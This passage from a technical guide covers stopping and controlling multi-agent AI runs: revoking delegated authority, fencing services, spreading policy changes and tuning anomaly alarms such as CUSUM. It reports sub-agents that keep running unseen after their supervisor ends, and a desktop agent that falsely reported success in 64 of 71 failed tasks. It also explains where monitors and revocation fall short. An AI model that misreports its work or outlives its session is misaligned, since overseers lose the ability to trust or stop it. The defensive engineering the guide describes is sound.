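| Derived token | A sub-agent goes on writing records with a token it obtained through the agent's | Refusing both tokens, and a list of any others derived from them |
| Remote task | Another company's agent finishes the task and starts further ones | A final status for the task and for everything it started |
| Queue entry | The mail worker takes it and sends the e-mail | A queue that refuses the old epoch, and an outcome for each entry already accepted |
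| Timer | A nightly job starts and corrects records | Disabling the timer and accounting for jobs it has already started |
| Webhook | A changed record triggers a call that starts new work | Removing the webhook and refusing calls already on their way |
| Reserved operation | A provider turns a hold into a finished transaction | A check when the provider confirms the hold, or proof that it can no longer take effect |

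*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after their supervisor has ended. It recommends that a supervising agent shut down its sub-agents when it shuts down. A supervisor that has crashed can't do this, so it is just as important to use the report's time limit on each agent's life and its caps on the number of sub-agents and their calls.

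### The queued e-mails

Suppose the mail worker has sent 200 of the 500 e-mails when the stop command arrives. It has taken another ten from the queue but not yet sent them, and 290 are still queued. If the orchestrator deletes the run's entries from the queue, those 290 will not be sent. The queue will then show as empty, but the worker will still send the ten it has already taken.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, produced this failure in NATS, a system that passes messages between programs. The test held a message inside the receiving program and then purged the queue. NATS's counters, which covered only the queue, correctly showed no messages stored, waiting for delivery or waiting for acknowledgement. When the test released the held message, the program still published its result in all 30 trials.

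The fix in that test was to track the receiving program's work and wait for it to finish before reporting a stop. With that change, nothing appeared after the report in any of 30 trials. Waiting wouldn't prevent the ten e-mails, but it would keep the orchestrator from telling the employee that everything had stopped while the e-mails were still going out.

To hold back queued requests after a run is revoked, the worker has to check the run's authority again just before sending them. Santos-Grueiro tested a late check in Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, by pausing a request after its permission check and then deleting the permission. Without a second check, Kubernetes denied new requests but still carried out the paused one in all 30 trials. With a second check after the pause, it refused the paused request in all 30. A small gap remained because the second check and the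 write were still separate operations.

### Revoking a whole tree

The obvious way to find a run's sub-agents is to record which agent started each one. According to HashiCorp's *Token authentication*, Vault, a program that stores secrets and issues tokens, similarly records which token created which. Revoking a token also revokes every token below it, which HashiCorp says prevents users from escaping revocation by generating an endless tree of child tokens.

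The tree contains only tokens that other tokens created. A program that logs in on its own receives a token without a parent, so revoking the billing agent's token wouldn't affect a sub-agent that logged in separately. Vault can also revoke every token issued through a particular login method, but that would probably stop many unrelated programs.

A descendant may also be offline when the revocation happens. In their work on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang describe a grandchild that later presents a stored permission. Their gate checks the whole line of descent whenever an agent attempts an effect, so it refuses the grandchild even if the grandchild starts long after the revocation. The grandchild can continue only under a new grant that doesn't derive from the revoked one.

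All of this assumes that each agent has one parent, but the mail worker has at least two. User A is the employee who started the migration, and user B is an accountant whose invoices the same worker sends. If A withdraws access, revoking the worker and everything below it also stops B's invoices. Leaving the worker running lets it send A's remaining e-mails, because B still authorizes it to run and all its requests reach the mail service under the worker's own account.

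The worker therefore has to record whose authority it is using for each job. Reid and colleagues treat the lack of such a record as a failure of attribution, since nobody can trace an action to the person who answers for it. Revocation fails too, because nobody can tell which jobs depend on the authority being withdrawn.

### Revoking one delegation

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) revokes delegations instead of agents. It represents agents as points and each delegation as an arrow, or edge, from the agent giving authority to the agent receiving it. Services accept the authority of some points, called roots, from the outset. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root.

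If $G$ is the graph and $\text{reach}(G)$ the set of agents that a root can reach, then revoking the edge $e$ should remove authority from

$$T(e,G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}).$$

These are the agents for which every path from a root went through $e$. In the billing run, A and B have each delegated to the mail worker, which has delegated to a formatting agent. If A revokes its delegation, the mail worker and the formatting agent keep their authority through B, whereas a tree revocation would have stopped them both.

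The same rule also prevents a revocation from missing agents it should reach. Suppose A's agent delegates to a second agent, which passes the work to a third at another company, and neither receives authority any other way. Both should lose their authority when A's agent withdraws its delegation. A revocation confined to the first company's records would miss the third agent.

The system must evaluate simultaneous revocations together. If A and B withdraw at the same moment and the system checks each withdrawal separately, each check will show that the other user's delegation still authorises the worker. The system then revokes nobody, although no valid path remains. For a set $R$ of revoked edges, it has to calculate $\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus R)$. It can also process the revocations one after another, provided that it deletes the first edge before it considers the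 second.

Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of two to four revocations in random graphs. In about 21% of the sets, working out each revocation's effects separately and then combining the results missed at least one agent. Random graphs can't show how often this happens in practice, but a policy change or a stolen key can easily lead an operator to withdraw many delegations at once.

They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. Tree revocation stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of them. Revocation limited to the initiator's own domain did so in 49.0%, but stopped too few agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal affected another domain. In the 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid path, VERA always kept the agent running, while tree revocation always stopped it.

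Those last two results follow from the definitions, so they test the software more than the idea. The finding that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with several parents is more informative, although the researchers had designed the workflows themselves. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Checking the signatures that prove the result took nearly half a second, but a gateway does this once per revocation rather than once per call.

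VERA's rule covers only jobs for which either A's or B's authority is enough. If a job needs both users' approval, either user's withdrawal should stop it, but the rule would let it continue.

The system also has to record each delegation, because a list of current permissions isn't enough to determine who should lose authority after a revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and Lee, 2026) proves that two histories can produce identical permissions and still require opposite decisions after the same revocation. For example, in one history the billing agent authorises a sub-agent, which authorises the mail worker. In another, the billing agent also authorises the mail worker directly. The same agents have authority in both histories, but if the sub-agent's delegation to the worker ends, the worker loses its authority only in the first.

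### Retiring one user's authority

VERA determines that the mail worker may continue, but it leaves open what happens to the e-mails that A's run has already queued there. Zhu and Wang address this with what they call root-scoped quiescence. The root here is one source of authority, such as user A's grant. Quiescence means that nothing can produce a new effect by relying on that grant, although the worker may be busy with other things. Their protocol has six parts:

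1. **Retire the epoch.** A durable central record, the ledger, raises the epoch of A's grant from, say, 4 to 5. In the same operation it fixes the list of services to check and of messages already sent under epoch 4.
2. **Stop issuing.** From that moment nobody can create, pass on or enlarge a permission under epoch 4. Permissions that already exist still work.
3. **Fence each service.** Every service that can produce an effect starts refusing epoch 4. It records the fence in the same log as the requests it accepts, so each request clearly comes before or after it.
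4. **List what is outstanding.** Each service reports every job, timer, token and hold that depends on epoch 4, and closes it or reports that it can't.
5. **Account for every message.** Each message on the fixed list must have exactly one outcome: a listed job accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the service enforces.
6. **Move shared work.** A job may continue if another valid grant covers it in full. The service switches the job to that grant in one indivisible step, without changing what the job will do.

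In the example of a queued message and a provider's hold, the worker that could complete A's transaction also serves B. Retiring the epoch affects neither the message nor the hold. If the provider accepts the confirmation before its fence is in place, the transaction stands, and the provider must issue a receipt that ties it to epoch 4 and shows that it came before the fence. If the confirmation comes later, the provider refuses it, even though the worker that sent it is authorized to act for B.

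B's own jobs carry B's grant, so the fences don't affect them. A job that A started can move to B only if B's grant is current and sufficient on its own. Zhu and Wang write the possible justifications as sets. With $\{\{A\},\{B\}\}$, either grant is enough and the job can move, but with $\{\{A,B\}\}$ the job needs both and has to stop. Until it moves, the job counts as A's, even if B could have authorised it.

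The move requires a fresh authorisation decision, which establishes that B's grant covers the job but not that B wants it. An accountant may be allowed to send migration notices to customers but not want to send A's, so an orchestrator should probably ask B first.

### A message between two empty queues

Suppose the billing system sends the last message in its outgoing queue to the mail service, then reports that the queue is empty. The mail service checks its incoming queue just before the message arrives and also reports that the queue is empty. Both reports are true, but the mail service will still send an e-mail once the message arrives. Checking more services wouldn't find the message, because it is in transit between the two.

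Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1980 as distributed termination detection. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) defines a computation as finished when every program is idle and no message is in transit. Safra's algorithm arranges the programs in a ring and sends a counter around it. Each program waits until it is idle, adds the number of messages it has sent since the counter's last visit, subtracts the number it has received, and passes the counter on.

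The total can be zero while a message is still in transit. A program may send a message just after the counter has left, and the recipient may count it as received when the counter arrives. The counter then subtracts one for a message it never added, which can cancel out a different message that is in transit. In Safra's algorithm, a program that has received a message therefore marks the counter, and a marked counter has to go round again. Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by giving every message its own identifier, so that one message can't cancel out another.

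Agents make the problem harder in two ways. The worker may stay active for B after A's authority has ended, so waiting for every program to become idle would take too long. It is also possible for every program to be idle while a timer is still set for tomorrow morning.

Fokkink and colleagues treat a computation as finished even if a crashed program's messages are still in transit, provided that the recipients know of the crash and won't act on them. A fence likewise keeps recipients from acting on messages from a stopped run. But their algorithm needs a detector that never mistakes a slow program for a crashed one, which requires known limits on delays. An orchestrator that relies on other companies' services rarely has such limits.

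### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

Zhu and Wang's checker combines the services' reports to reach one of three verdicts. It returns "not stopped" if it finds evidence of something live, such as an open job, a message without an outcome or an effect accepted after a fence. This verdict takes priority, so one open job is enough even if other reports are missing. The checker returns "cannot tell" if it finds nothing live but a report is missing, out of date or in conflict with another. It returns "stopped" only if it has complete and consistent evidence from every service on the list.

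The rule that a timeout never changes "cannot tell" to "stopped" matters most for a service that neither lists its jobs nor accepts a fence. Such a service may have no work left, or it may hold a delayed callback that will charge a customer next week, and the orchestrator can't observe any difference. Reporting "stopped" after an hour of silence would be wrong in the second case, and waiting longer would help only if the callback fired during the wait.

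If a provider cancels unconfirmed holds after ten minutes, and the allowance for clock error is known, then waiting out both periods gives evidence that an unconfirmed hold has been cancelled. An orchestrator's own timeout shows only how long it has waited. When the status is "cannot tell", operators can still act, for example by cutting off the unresponsive service's network access, but they shouldn't record the run as stopped.

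### What seventeen cases can show

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases, and all had the expected outcome. In some cases, a worker had already scheduled an effect, and the controller's next step varied from case to case.

| Action by the controller | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the work and received an acknowledgement | 2 of 2 |
| Also retired the epoch, without a fence | 1 of 1 |
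| Also retired the epoch and fenced the service | 0 of 2 |

The comparison shows that the fence caused the refusal. The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the revocation. Other cases covered missing reports, messages in transit, a job that moved from A to B, and a job that needed both users' grants but presented only B's.

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes. It also rejected all 44 altered versions of the recorded traces, in which the researchers had, for example, made a message appear to be sent after the revocation. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints so that a simple tampering check would find nothing wrong.

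A test suite like this can show that the program follows its rules in situations its designers thought of, and a single failure would have exposed a real fault. But the 17 cases were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Even if they had been a random sample, a system that failed 16% of the time would pass all of them about once in 20 attempts. The tests also only created harmless records on one machine, without contacting any outside service, so the results don't show whether a real mail provider or payment company could supply the necessary reports.

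The general guarantee is proved under assumptions, two of which are hard to meet. The list of services and message channels must be complete, and every protected effect must pass through a service that enforces the fence.

### The cost of a complete register

To meet the first assumption, every program that starts a job, creates a token or sets a timer has to register it with the authority behind it. The program has to register a job before starting it, because a crash between the two steps would otherwise leave the job running but unlisted. The register must also be updated as agents create new agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* counts revocation across such changing delegations among the problems that established distributed-systems techniques don't solve on their own.

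Even a careful register can miss work already under way. In Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages, a revocation was complete once every server had applied it. This blocked new requests, but a request that had already passed its check could still write afterwards. In the corrected version, each request records its epoch and holds a lease until its write is finished. A revocation closes the epoch and waits for the old leases to end, while unrelated requests continue. In the test installation, the full version reduced throughput by 15 to 19%.

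That repair needed access to the point inside Kafka where the write happens. An orchestrator has no such access to a commercial mail or payment service, so it depends on what the provider offers. Santos-Grueiro examined eight operations in detail and could not reach a verdict on seven, because the evidence didn't show where the effect took place, which permission the work relied on, or what a successful reply meant. This was a test of whether the analysis would abstain, so seven in eight isn't an estimate for services in general.

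One uncooperative service can keep the verdict at "cannot tell" indefinitely. For the billing run, the company could instead put the fence in the mail worker, which it controls, and make the worker the only program with credentials for the mail service. The register then needs to cover the worker's jobs but not the provider's internal queues. An e-mail the provider has already accepted counts as an effect from before the fence, even if the customer hasn't received it yet.

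## Applying a changed policy to runs already under way

When a user withdraws a grant, the orchestrator can identify which authority has to end. A policy change is less specific, because it can affect hundreds of runs at once and each may still have permission for most of its work. The company has to get the new rule to every gateway and decide what to do about work that began under the old one.

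### How a new rule reaches the gateways

Companies often keep their rules on a central policy server and give each gateway a copy so that the gateway can decide quickly. Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that makes such decisions, downloads its rules in bundles. In an example configuration from its documentation, it requests a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds. More frequent requests shorten the delay before a new rule arrives but add load to the server and the network. With long polling, the server instead holds each request open until it has an update or the request times out, so a new rule can go out almost immediately.

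Other systems take longer. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, picks up an administrator's new settings when it next starts or at an hourly check. The billing run, at two calls a second, could make 7,200 calls in an hour. Anthropic also warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a rollout. An administrator can require a minimum version, but this only prevents outdated copies from starting and doesn't end a session already running.

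Reusing earlier decisions adds a further delay. If a gateway polls for policy changes every 20 seconds and reuses each decision for 30, the billing agent, at two calls a second, could make 100 calls after the company publishes a ban. Storing the policy version with each decision removes the 30-second delay, because the gateway then reuses only decisions made under its current rules, and the agent can make at most 40 calls.

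### The "new enemy" problem

A short delay can do more harm than you would expect from the number of calls if the data also changes. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system keeps copies of the permissions in data centres around the world, so most checks can use a nearby copy, which may be slightly out of date.

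Pang and colleagues describe a "new enemy" problem. In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material. If a server checks the old list, Bob can read what Charlie added. The problem can also arise when a server applies changes to two lists out of order. In another case, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list, and Charlie then moves documents into the folder, where they inherit that list. A server that has applied only Charlie's change would show Bob the documents.

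The billing run could fail in the same way. The company bars agents from a folder of customer notes, and an employee then adds bank details to it, believing no agent can read them. A gateway still using rules from ten seconds earlier would give the agent those details.

Zanzibar prevents this by recording the order of changes:

1. When Charlie saves the new material, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may do so. Zanzibar checks this against the latest permissions.
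2. Zanzibar returns a token, called a zookie, containing a timestamp later than every earlier permission change. The service saves it with the material.
3. When Bob tries to read the material, the service sends the zookie with its request. Zanzibar must then use permissions at least as recent as the timestamp, which include Bob's removal.

Checking the latest permissions every time would also work but would require slow communication between distant data centres. With zookies, Pang and colleagues could answer most checks locally. The protection covers new material, so Bob might still read the old text for a short time.

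Zanzibar handles changes to general rules, such as "every editor may also view", separately. Its servers load these changes at different times, so for each request Zanzibar uses one version of the rules that every server in the cluster has. This prevents any decision from mixing old and new rules, but a slow server can delay a new rule for the whole cluster.

### Version numbers on permissions

A gateway with the new rule may still receive permissions that the orchestrator issued under the old one. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each permission list the epoch and the version of everything else the decision depended on. A permission for the billing agent might list epoch 5, policy version 12 and delegation version 3. Once the company publishes policy version 13, the gateway refuses that permission. The agent can request a new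 one, which requires a complete decision under the current rules.

The list should include only versions that matter to the action. Otherwise, an edit to the company's calendar rules would invalidate every billing permission, much as Santos-Grueiro's overly broad ticket versions caused needless refusals. Version numbers also don't shorten the delivery delay, because a gateway that hasn't received version 13 will keep accepting version 12.

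### Four ways to treat work in progress

Suppose the rule changes ten minutes into the billing run, which needs another 40 minutes to finish.

| Choice | Effect on the billing run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finish under the old rule | It makes up to 4,800 more calls | The new rule doesn't protect anyone from this run |
| Re-check each next action | The gateway refuses what the new rule forbids and allows the rest | The agent may leave gaps or waste money retrying |
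| Pause for review | The agent waits while a person decides | Records stay divided between two systems |
| Terminate | The gateway refuses every call and the orchestrator ends the processes | Harmless work stops too |

**When a rule is tightened**, it is usually best to check each remaining action against the new rule. If agents may no longer write bank details, the billing run can still move names and addresses. Letting it finish under the old rule would mean writing bank details for 40 more minutes after the company had decided to stop. Terminating it would needlessly leave about four-fifths of the customers in the old system.

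*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a suitable check, in which a policy engine outside the agent evaluates each proposed action in light of the steps the run has already taken. To save time, however, the design checks some rules only when an agent registers or starts a task, including one that limits the agent's working hours. If the company shortened those hours during the billing run, the engine wouldn't apply the change until the next run, so the orchestrator has to repeat the starting checks whenever such a rule changes.

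A new rule about sequences of actions may depend on earlier events that the engine has not kept track of. For speed, Kaptein and colleagues have the engine keep a short summary of each run instead of re-reading its whole history. The summary holds what the existing rules need, such as whether a person has given approval. If a new rule forbids e-mails from any agent that has read bank details, the summary may not show whether the billing agent has done so. The orchestrator would then have to work this out from the full log or pause the agent's e-mails until it had.

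A pause also makes sense when nobody is sure what the new rule covers. If the company bans agents from contacting customers "about payments", somebody has to decide whether that includes migration notices. The e-mails can wait while the migration continues. After the reviewer decides, the gateway should check the action again, because circumstances may have changed in the meantime, as in Peng and Wu's example of the shared credits.

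When a policy is tightened, there are two good reasons to let a run finish under the old rule: the new rule has a later start date, or stopping between two linked writes would do more damage than completing them. An exception for linked writes should name them and set a deadline, because otherwise an agent that runs for weeks can keep following the old rule the whole time.

**A loosened rule** rarely justifies interrupting a run. If a new rule lets agents write bank details, a billing run already under way can safely continue without doing so, and an agent that needs the new permission can request it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual design without measurements, requires approval before a loosening takes effect, but applies a tightening immediately and informs the people concerned afterwards. This seems right, because a mistaken tightening mostly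 causes delay, while a mistaken loosening can allow an irreversible action. Urgent services that agents keep running, such as a hospital's booking system, might be an exception, since refusing good actions there can also do lasting harm.

Goujon also gives a rollback a new epoch number instead of restoring the old one, so permissions that the company invalidated during the change stay invalid.

**An emergency ban** calls for termination. If the company discovers that the new billing system is corrupting records, re-checking against a bundle that arrives 20 seconds later would allow 40 more writes. The orchestrator should fence the billing system immediately, then cancel queued work and end the processes. If the ban was a mistake, the company can start a new run, but it may not be able to recover corrupted records.

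### Refusing an outdated action is half the job

Suppose a new rule requires migration notices to go to account managers instead of customers. The gateway correctly refuses an e-mail addressed to a customer under the old rule, but the account manager still needs to be told about the migration, so a person or a program has to write a new e-mail.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of this problem in *Deny Without Disabling* by having teams of AI agents propose actions on protected records while the policy changed. The first of two experiments had 240 cases per condition, of which 120 required an action that the new policy allowed.

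| Condition in the first experiment | Wrong actions, out of 240 cases | Required actions completed, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the remembered policy | 120 | 0 |
| Re-read the current policy, then propose | 1 | 120 |
| Re-read, propose, then check the version | 0 | 83 |

The version check required each proposal to have a valid link to the current policy version and to the messages that led to it. Of the 240 proposals, 70 failed, which prevented one wrong action and 37 right ones. Blocking that many right actions to prevent one wrong one might be acceptable for deletions, but not for routine notices.

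The second experiment tested recovery from an outdated proposal on separate cases, again with 240 cases and 120 required actions per condition. In the first condition, a version check rejected every outdated proposal, so the agents completed none of the required actions. In the second, Zhang and colleagues explained the mismatch and allowed one new attempt, but the agents still completed none. About 79% of the new proposals were valid under the current policy, but none met all the requirements for linking to its version and source messages. In the third, the agents re-read the policy before making a fresh proposal, and they completed all 120. None of the three conditions produced a wrong action.

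The last condition achieved its perfect score without a version check. Only 72% of its proposals had the links that such a check requires, so adding one would probably have blocked some good actions, as it did in the first experiment. It may work better to have ordinary software attach the links. In another of the paper's tests, the models' records of which messages led to an action were complete in 69% of cases, while records kept by the surrounding software were complete in all of them. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may repair their proposals more reliably.

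An orchestrator can easily miss this kind of failure. In the recovery experiment, the condition that only refused outdated proposals passed a separate test of task completion in all 240 cases, even though it completed none of the required actions. For the billing run, the orchestrator should therefore list each refused notice as unfinished, give the agent the current rule and ask for a new proposal.

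### Old rules in an agent's memory

Re-reading helps only if the agent finds the current rule. Many agents look things up in a memory store, which keeps facts from earlier work and returns those most similar to a question. Some stores mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it as a record. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether five such systems stop outdated rules from reaching agents.

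They gave each store an old rule and its replacement, for example an old rule that one reviewer could approve a software release. A model then received the store's answer to an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The tests covered nine scenarios and nine models. Revocation failed in three ways:

- **The store never recorded it.** This happened in cognee, langmem and mem0 when the researchers supplied the change as plain text.
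- **The store recorded it but hid the mark.** Zep returned old rules without telling the application that they were invalid.
- **The store exposed the mark but ignored it in searches.** Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it when the researchers switched off its usual filter.

In mem0 and Graphiti, the two systems that expose their marks on outdated records, the old rule ranked above its replacement in every scenario. The models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. Filtering out marked records reduced this to zero. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts reduced it only to 37%, because the text didn't show which rule was outdated. Half of the 1,620 trials used mem0 with its filter off, so they don't describe its normal behaviour, but Graphiti's rate with its default settings was 44%.

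Shen and colleagues propose a guard between the agent and its memory. It removes records marked as revoked, then looks for conflicting records on the same subject and withholds the older one. If the order is unclear, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version inferred the order from the search ranking. With one memory store, that version withheld the current rule and raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 100%.

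The guard matched the filter's perfect result where marks existed, but did less well without reliable marks. On Zep, unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. On Graphiti and cognee, when the rules arrived as plain text, unsafe actions were slightly more common with the guard than without it.

An agent can also save a decision based on an old rule as a new memory, which no filter will flag as outdated. When such decisions were stored directly in Graphiti, later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs despite the filter. Graphiti's normal process for saving text kept only 6% of the decisions as current records, and later agents then took the unsafe action in 8% to 13% of runs. Having a second agent review the first helped little. Without a filter, a reviewer that used the same store made the same unsafe choice in 341 of 354 runs.

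An orchestrator should give agents the current rules directly from the policy server, and the gateway should never rely on an agent's memory of them. A gateway with the right rule can block an unsafe action, but an agent that keeps finding the old rule will keep proposing that action.

### One rule for a mixed fleet

A company may run agents from several suppliers, each with its own settings and tool formats. Updating them one by one would be slow, and any agent somebody forgot would keep following the old rule. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts a shared checkpoint between the agents and their tools. Small adapters translate each action, whether a click on a screen or a call to a program, into a common description of who is acting, on what and with which data. An administrator installs a rule once in a central store, and the checkpoint applies it to every matching action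 without changes to the agents, their models or their prompts.

The checkpoint also records where sensitive data came from. If one agent looks up a phone number in a contacts list and another tries to put it in an e-mail, the checkpoint can identify the number without relying on the second agent's description of it. A rule can therefore cover a sequence of actions that no single agent sees in full.

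Chen and colleagues tested rule changes in 30 cases, half of which the checkpoint should have blocked. The checkpoint decided 27 correctly, including all six basic tests of a newly installed rule. The three errors occurred in matching actions to the rule, not in delivering it. These results are encouraging but limited, because most fleets need many gateways, and each one still has to receive the rule.

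Each new kind of tool also needs an adapter, and the checkpoint can't stop actions that bypass it. In the billing run, one new rule could cover the agent and its three sub-agents, even if they came from different suppliers. The rule would cover the mail worker only if the company had routed the worker's e-mails through the checkpoint.

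## Stopping a run when an anomaly score crosses a threshold

When a company changes a policy, the gateway can check each action against the new rule. An anomaly alarm means only that a run looks unusual. While the run keeps making calls, the orchestrator has to decide how unusual a run must be to justify intervening, and how forcefully to intervene.

### From a log of calls to a score

Detectors use the records that the harness and the gateway keep. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes a monitoring platform that logs an agent's model calls, tool calls, refused calls and the web hosts it contacts, and compares the tools it used with those in its plan. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds the arguments and cost of calls, and recommends learning what is normal separately for each deployment. A separate baseline matters for the billing run because it moves far more data than most agents do.

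The simplest detectors count events. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a gateway looks for identical calls, repeated errors and loops without progress, and reacts when a count reaches a limit set in advance. Other detectors combine several measurements into one score. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) takes an agent's last 20 events and measures how often it used each tool, how varied its arguments were and how it timed its calls. The score is the distance from normal behaviour:

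$$D = \sqrt{(\varphi-\mu)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\varphi-\mu)}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the list of current measurements, $\mu$ is their normal average, $\Sigma$ describes how they usually vary together, and $\lambda I$ is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. This is called the Mahalanobis distance, which can detect unusual combinations of measurements. The billing agent normally reads more data when it makes more calls, so making many calls while reading little data could produce a high score even if both figures were within their usual ranges.

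Such scores track an agent's actions better than the content of what it writes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a monitor trained only on healthy runs against ATBench, a set of agent runs labeled safe or unsafe. The monitor detected 31% of the unsafe runs overall, including 51% of those in which the agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information. A billing agent that wrote wrong amounts at its usual pace might therefore look healthy.

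### Fixed thresholds and repeated checks

The simplest rule stops a run the first time its score $x_t$ reaches a limit $c$:

$$\text{stop at the first } t \text{ with } x_t \ge c.$$

A threshold can stop a run as soon as activity spikes, but it has to suit the job. A rule against making ten calls in five seconds would stop the billing run even when it was working at its normal pace.

A less obvious problem is that the detector checks the score many times. If a healthy run has probability $a$ of crossing the limit at each check, and the checks are independent, then the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

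$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

If a monitor checks a run once a minute and each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 50-minute billing run has a 39% chance of at least one. Real scores from neighbouring minutes tend to be similar, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still well above 1%.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, found this kind of excess in agents that answer questions. A second model scored the agent after every step, and the system flagged a run if its estimated chance of success ever fell below 40%. On one dataset, it flagged 60% of successful runs, more than the 40% maximum that the threshold might suggest.

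The usual fix is to set the threshold using whole runs. The operator records the highest score in each healthy run and chooses a threshold that only, say, 5% of those scores exceed. About 5% of new healthy runs will then be stopped by mistake, however many checks each contains, as long as they resemble the recorded runs.

### Adding up small deviations

A fixed threshold can miss a run that gets slightly worse and stays that way. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from factory quality control that adds up such deviations. As SAS's *XCHART Statement*, the documentation for a statistics program, explains, a conventional control chart judges each sample separately, while CUSUM uses all samples so far. The rule is

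$$W_0=0,\qquad W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+z_t-k),\qquad \text{stop when } W_t\ge h,$$

where $z_t$ is the latest score in standard deviations above normal, $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation and $h$ is the alarm limit. A common choice for $k$ is half the shift that the operator wants to detect.

Suppose the gateway normally refuses four of the billing run's calls each minute, with a standard deviation of two. With $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, a small but lasting rise produces an alarm in minute 7:

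| Minute | Refused calls | $z_t$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 8 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

A fixed limit of three standard deviations, or ten refused calls, would never have fired. But if the gateway refused 12 calls in one minute, the fixed limit would fire immediately, while $W$ would rise only to 3.5, so an operator can reasonably use both rules.

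SAS describes one way to choose $h$ and $k$, based on the average time to an alarm, which should be long for a healthy process and short for a faulty one. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the settings above give a false alarm about every 16 hours on average and detect a shift of one standard deviation in about ten minutes. CUSUM with a fixed limit will therefore stop any healthy run that lasts long enough.

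### A test that remains valid at every check

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole run, whatever its length and however often anyone looks. It compares how probable the observations so far would be in a bad run and in a healthy one:

$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{bad}}(x_1,\dots,x_t)}{p_{\text{healthy}}(x_1,\dots,x_t)},\qquad \text{stop when } M_t\ge \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the gateway refuses one call in 30 in a healthy run and four in 30 in a bad run. $M$ starts at 1. Each refused call multiplies it by 4, and each accepted call multiplies it by 26/29. In a healthy run, the average multiplier is

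$$\tfrac{1}{30}\cdot 4+\tfrac{29}{30}\cdot\tfrac{26}{29}=1.$$

So $M$ behaves like the money of somebody who makes fair bets that the run is bad, an interpretation that *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a bettor can get rich. For a healthy run,

$$\Pr\bigl(\textstyle\sup_t M_t\ge 1/\alpha\bigr)\le\alpha.$$

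To see why, take $\alpha=0.01$ and suppose many bettors start with $1 each and quit on reaching $100. The bets are fair and nobody can go below zero, so the average amount can't exceed $1. If more than 1% of the bettors reached $100, their money alone would push the average above $1. By the same reasoning, at most 1% of healthy runs can ever trigger the stop. In the billing run, five refusals among the first 25 calls would bring $M$ to about 115 and stop the run after about 12 seconds.

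This test reacts slowly to trouble that begins late. After one ordinary minute, with 4 refused and 116 accepted calls, $M$ has fallen to about 0.0008, and later evidence has to make up that loss before $M$ can reach 100. CUSUM avoids this because $W$ never falls below zero.

The guarantee also requires the right probabilities, which operators have to estimate. When Sadhuka and colleagues used estimated probabilities with a variant of Ville's threshold meant to limit false alarms to 40%, they got false alarms in 41% of successful runs. They preferred to set the threshold from the highest scores in known successful runs. On the same dataset, this reduced false alarms to 31%, and the test still caught 78% of failing runs.

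### How CURA sets its alarm

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent attempted 361 tasks from the benchmark OSWorld and fully solved 290. It reported success in 64 of the 71 failures, so an operator who relied on the agent's reports would have missed those 64.

CURA reads the agent's log and screenshots without changing the agent. Its score combines six signals, including the number of tokens the agent writes, how often its reasoning mentions changing approach, and whether it still reaches new screens. Kumar and colleagues calibrate the alarm in three steps:

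1. They divide successful runs into two groups and use one to learn the normal level and spread of each signal.
2. They replay the CUSUM rule on the other group, starting with a very high alarm limit and lowering it step by step.
3. At each limit, they test whether the false-alarm rate is below the chosen maximum, and they keep the last limit that passes before the first failure.

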